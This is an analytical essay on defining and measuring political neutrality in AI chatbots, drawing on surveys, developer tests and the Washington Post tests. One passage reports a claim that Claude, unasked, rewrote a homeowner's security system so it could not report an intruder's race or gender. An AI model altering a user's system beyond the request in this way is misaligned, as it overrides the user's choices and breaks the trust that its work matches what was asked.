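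Neither document sets a test that a model must pass. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for doing little about existing contracts. But the order told OMB to leave vendors room for different approaches, and an official test would have imposed one definition of neutrality on all of them. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The order doesn't stop companies that sell nothing to the government from building partisan chatbots.

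### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes a definition of neutrality that people can test by survey. The neutral answer to a controversial question is the one that the most people on each side consider fair to their view, provided that approval is equal on both sides. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. The table gives invented figures for four possible answers about the minimum wage.

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
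|---|---|---|
| Argues for the increase | 80% | 45% |
| Gives the best case for each side | 68% | 66% |
| Makes vague remarks about the economy | 55% | 55% |
| Refuses to answer | 30% | 30% |

The vague answer and the refusal each get equal approval from the two sides, but both sides prefer the answer that gives each side's best case. The definition therefore rules them out, because it first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Two answers remain here, and the definition selects the one with the smaller approval gap, 2 points rather than 35.

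Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tried this on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were ordinary answers from different models. They had GPT 5.4 write the other three: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. 7,434 Americans each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many issues each kind of answer won by the definition.

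| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

Liberals liked the ordinary answers of four of the five models more than conservatives did. Both sides liked Grok's about equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer got higher approval from one side without lowering the other's. Instructing GPT to be balanced raised its approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by only 0.03 among liberals, which means much of its lean was easy to remove.

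The averages don't show some strong objections to balanced answers. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant complained that school vouchers don't have two sides because their supporters are wrong.

The definition also favors a side that is hard to please. Suppose 70% of supporters and 38% of opponents approve of one answer, while 45% of supporters and 40% of opponents approve of another. The definition selects the second answer because its gap is smaller, even though it loses 25 points among supporters to gain two among opponents. The balanced answers' nearly equal scores suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in the study, but it could be on an issue where one side distrusts chatbots altogether.

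Both sides might also approve of the same falsehood, so Stray and colleagues chose questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that scrutiny from opponents will encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this.

### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger, and a moderate answer is also a political position. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Training data and human raters also introduce biases. Because a model's answers vary, it can be neutral on average and still give a biased answer to a particular user.

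Some of these points support a weaker claim than the one in the title. If neutrality presupposes tolerance, a chatbot can't be neutral between tolerance and intolerance, but it could still be neutral about the minimum wage. Presenting both sides' arguments is also not the same as recommending a compromise between them. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality, in how people justify political principles, may be possible for those who accept the values behind it.

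"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. Across all its answers, it can treat every user alike, reflect each user's own politics, or come with a public account of its biases. The eighth way is for a market to offer many chatbots with different leanings.

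These methods conflict. A chatbot that treats every user alike can't also reflect each user's politics, and one that refuses to answer isn't presenting all reasonable views. A company that promises to be "as neutral as possible" has therefore promised little until it says which method it will use.

Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, after deciding what kind of answer each type of question called for. On matters of political opinion, they wanted several viewpoints. GPT-4o gave them 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8% of its answers. On questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, they wanted a direct answer, so they judged Claude too cautious for giving several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. These models are old by now, but the test still shows that giving several viewpoints can count as neutral on taxes and evasive on human rights. The researchers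 call their choices subjective, and someone who thinks a particular right is open to debate would have scored Claude differently.

### Tests by developers and a newspaper

Anthropic says it trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) describes as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. In Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, a model receives pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. Another model grades whether it helped equally well with both. OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, uses political questions in neutral and slanted wordings. A model checks each answer for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own.

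The two tests can give different results. A chatbot that wrote a one-sided essay for anyone who asked could do well on Anthropic's test if its essays for both sides were equally good, although no single essay would be balanced. Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests don't use human readers' judgements, define key terms such as "balance" and "bias" loosely, and treat every issue as a contest between liberals and conservatives. In the researchers' own data, positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with that division. However, a company can run an automated test after every update, which would be impractical with a survey of 7,434 people.

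In June 2026, the Washington Post tested six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya (Vivek, 2026, *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*). Arya belongs to Gab, a right-wing social media platform. The Post classified answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*). Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of cases and both sides in 57%, The Decoder reported. Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides (Business Today, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them.

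The test drew on a 2025 study by Westwood and colleagues at Stanford and Dartmouth. They measured bias by asking more than 10,000 Americans whether answers by 24 models to 30 political questions favoured Democrats or Republicans. On 18 of the questions, people from both parties thought that nearly all the models leaned left. A lean that Democrats also notice is harder to dismiss, though the facts may have favoured the left on some of these questions.

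The Post's results differ from those of Stray and colleagues. Gemini looked far more balanced than Claude in the Post's test, but in the survey by Stray and colleagues, the gap between conservative and liberal approval was about the same for both, at 0.07 and 0.06. Grok leaned left in the Post's test, but conservatives and liberals in the survey approved of it equally. Different questions and model versions may explain part of this, but the studies also measured different things, since the Post classified the arguments in an answer and Stray and colleagues asked people whether they approved of it. The results all point to a left lean in ChatGPT, but they don't support a single ranking of chatbots by neutrality.

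### Whether a result carries over to other uses

Most tests use direct questions, but people also use chatbots to write articles, essays and scripts. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, studied how much such tasks change which of two options a model chooses, using five models and more than 1.2 million choices.

In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. The question came either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared the choices between each pair of settings for every model and trait, making 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of all comparisons and in 31% of those on the more factual traits, democracy and life expectancy. The setting affected the choices far more than the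 wording of the question did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smallest model, a version of Llama, was the least sensitive, with 15.

All five models ranked the richer countries of the Global North higher than usual when asked the question on its own, and lower than usual when writing a video script. A test that used only bare questions would therefore have measured each model near one end of its range.

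In a second experiment, the models weighed 50 outcomes against one another, including lives saved in different regions. Their ranking of the outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. A model that would trade two units of one good for one unit of another in a school essay might require about five in a news article.

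The study didn't measure left-right bias, so it can't show that Claude's 43% would change if people asked it for news articles, but it gives buyers good reason not to assume the figure would stay the same. Stray and colleagues found a similar effect within politics, where approval fell when the user's question was slanted. An agency that wants a chatbot to summarise public comments should test it on that task.

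### Vance's accusation and the replies

Vice President JD Vance accused the AI industry of political bias in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. According to Webindia123, he said the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive. He said that without accountability to the public, they would filter what people see. As an example, he said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender.

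Vance has good reason to be concerned. A few companies decide what values their chatbots express to an enormous number of people who never voted for them. Some of these decisions are made openly. According to *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to give it good judgement and an ethical character. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan School of Information, also thinks such decisions can build in biases, including some that go beyond party politics, and wants companies to be clear about their values. In several tests, the most popular chatbots leaned left.

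If Claude changed the security system as Vance described, and the homeowner hadn't asked for it, Claude was at fault by the homeowner's own standard. But one incident can't show how often such things happen, or that anyone at Anthropic intended it.

Molloy (2026) replies in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance made an exception for the one developer who has been caught pushing politics into a chatbot's answers. This is a strong objection to the exception, though it doesn't show that the other companies are neutral.

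The Post's results are better evidence against the claim that chatbots lean left because their creators do. Gab says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but it also leaned left. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs. If so, replacing progressive developers with conservative ones wouldn't be enough to remove the lean.

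Developers can still influence a chatbot's politics. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all but Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted. Brookings also warns that companies would undermine trust too by making their chatbots more conservative to please officials. Vance asks whom these systems answer to, and the question applies equally to a company under pressure from the government that buys its products.

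### Whether people who disagree can accept one definition

Choosing a definition of neutrality is itself a value judgment. Someone who cares most about truth will put accuracy first, while someone who worries about a divided country may prefer answers that both sides approve of. Even a developer who has settled on balance must decide which questions have two sides. Stray and colleagues could separate carbon taxes from climate science fairly easily, but the minimum wage is harder because people disagree about both its effect on jobs and how much job losses matter.

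Some definitions of neutrality are more partisan than others. Stray and colleagues appeal to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Maximum equal approval does well by this standard because the rule stays the same if the two sides change places, unlike a rule that names only one side's dogmas. The order's neutrality principle gives DEI as its only example. OMB's restatement leaves the example out, so it is easier to defend to a progressive. The standard applies to progressives too, since anyone who excuses a left-leaning chatbot because the left has better values would have to let conservatives excuse a right-leaning one on the same grounds.

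Symmetry alone isn't enough, since a rule that gave equal space to astronomers and people who believe the earth is flat would also be symmetrical. *AI’s Political Architecture* describes an American precedent, the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, which required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics feared that it would give fringe views too much weight, and many people believe that broadcasters responded by avoiding controversial subjects. A similar rule for chatbots could have both effects. Maximum equal approval at least discourages avoidance, because a refusal scores badly if both sides would rather have an answer.

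Someone who sees only one side to school vouchers has no moral reason to want a balanced answer about them, but may have a practical one. If opponents of vouchers might control the most popular chatbot next year, a supporter is safer with a rule that requires balanced answers no matter who controls it. The same applies to an opponent if supporters might control it. This argument is weakest for people who expect their own side to stay in control.

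People also don't all have to use the same chatbot. Stray and colleagues accept that some AI systems should argue for a cause, and want only that some widely trusted neutral ones exist alongside them. The executive order lets developers include ideological judgements that users can readily see. Someone who finds it offensive to hear both sides on abortion could use a chatbot that openly takes a side. A public library would have good reason to offer a balanced chatbot, because it serves people on both sides.
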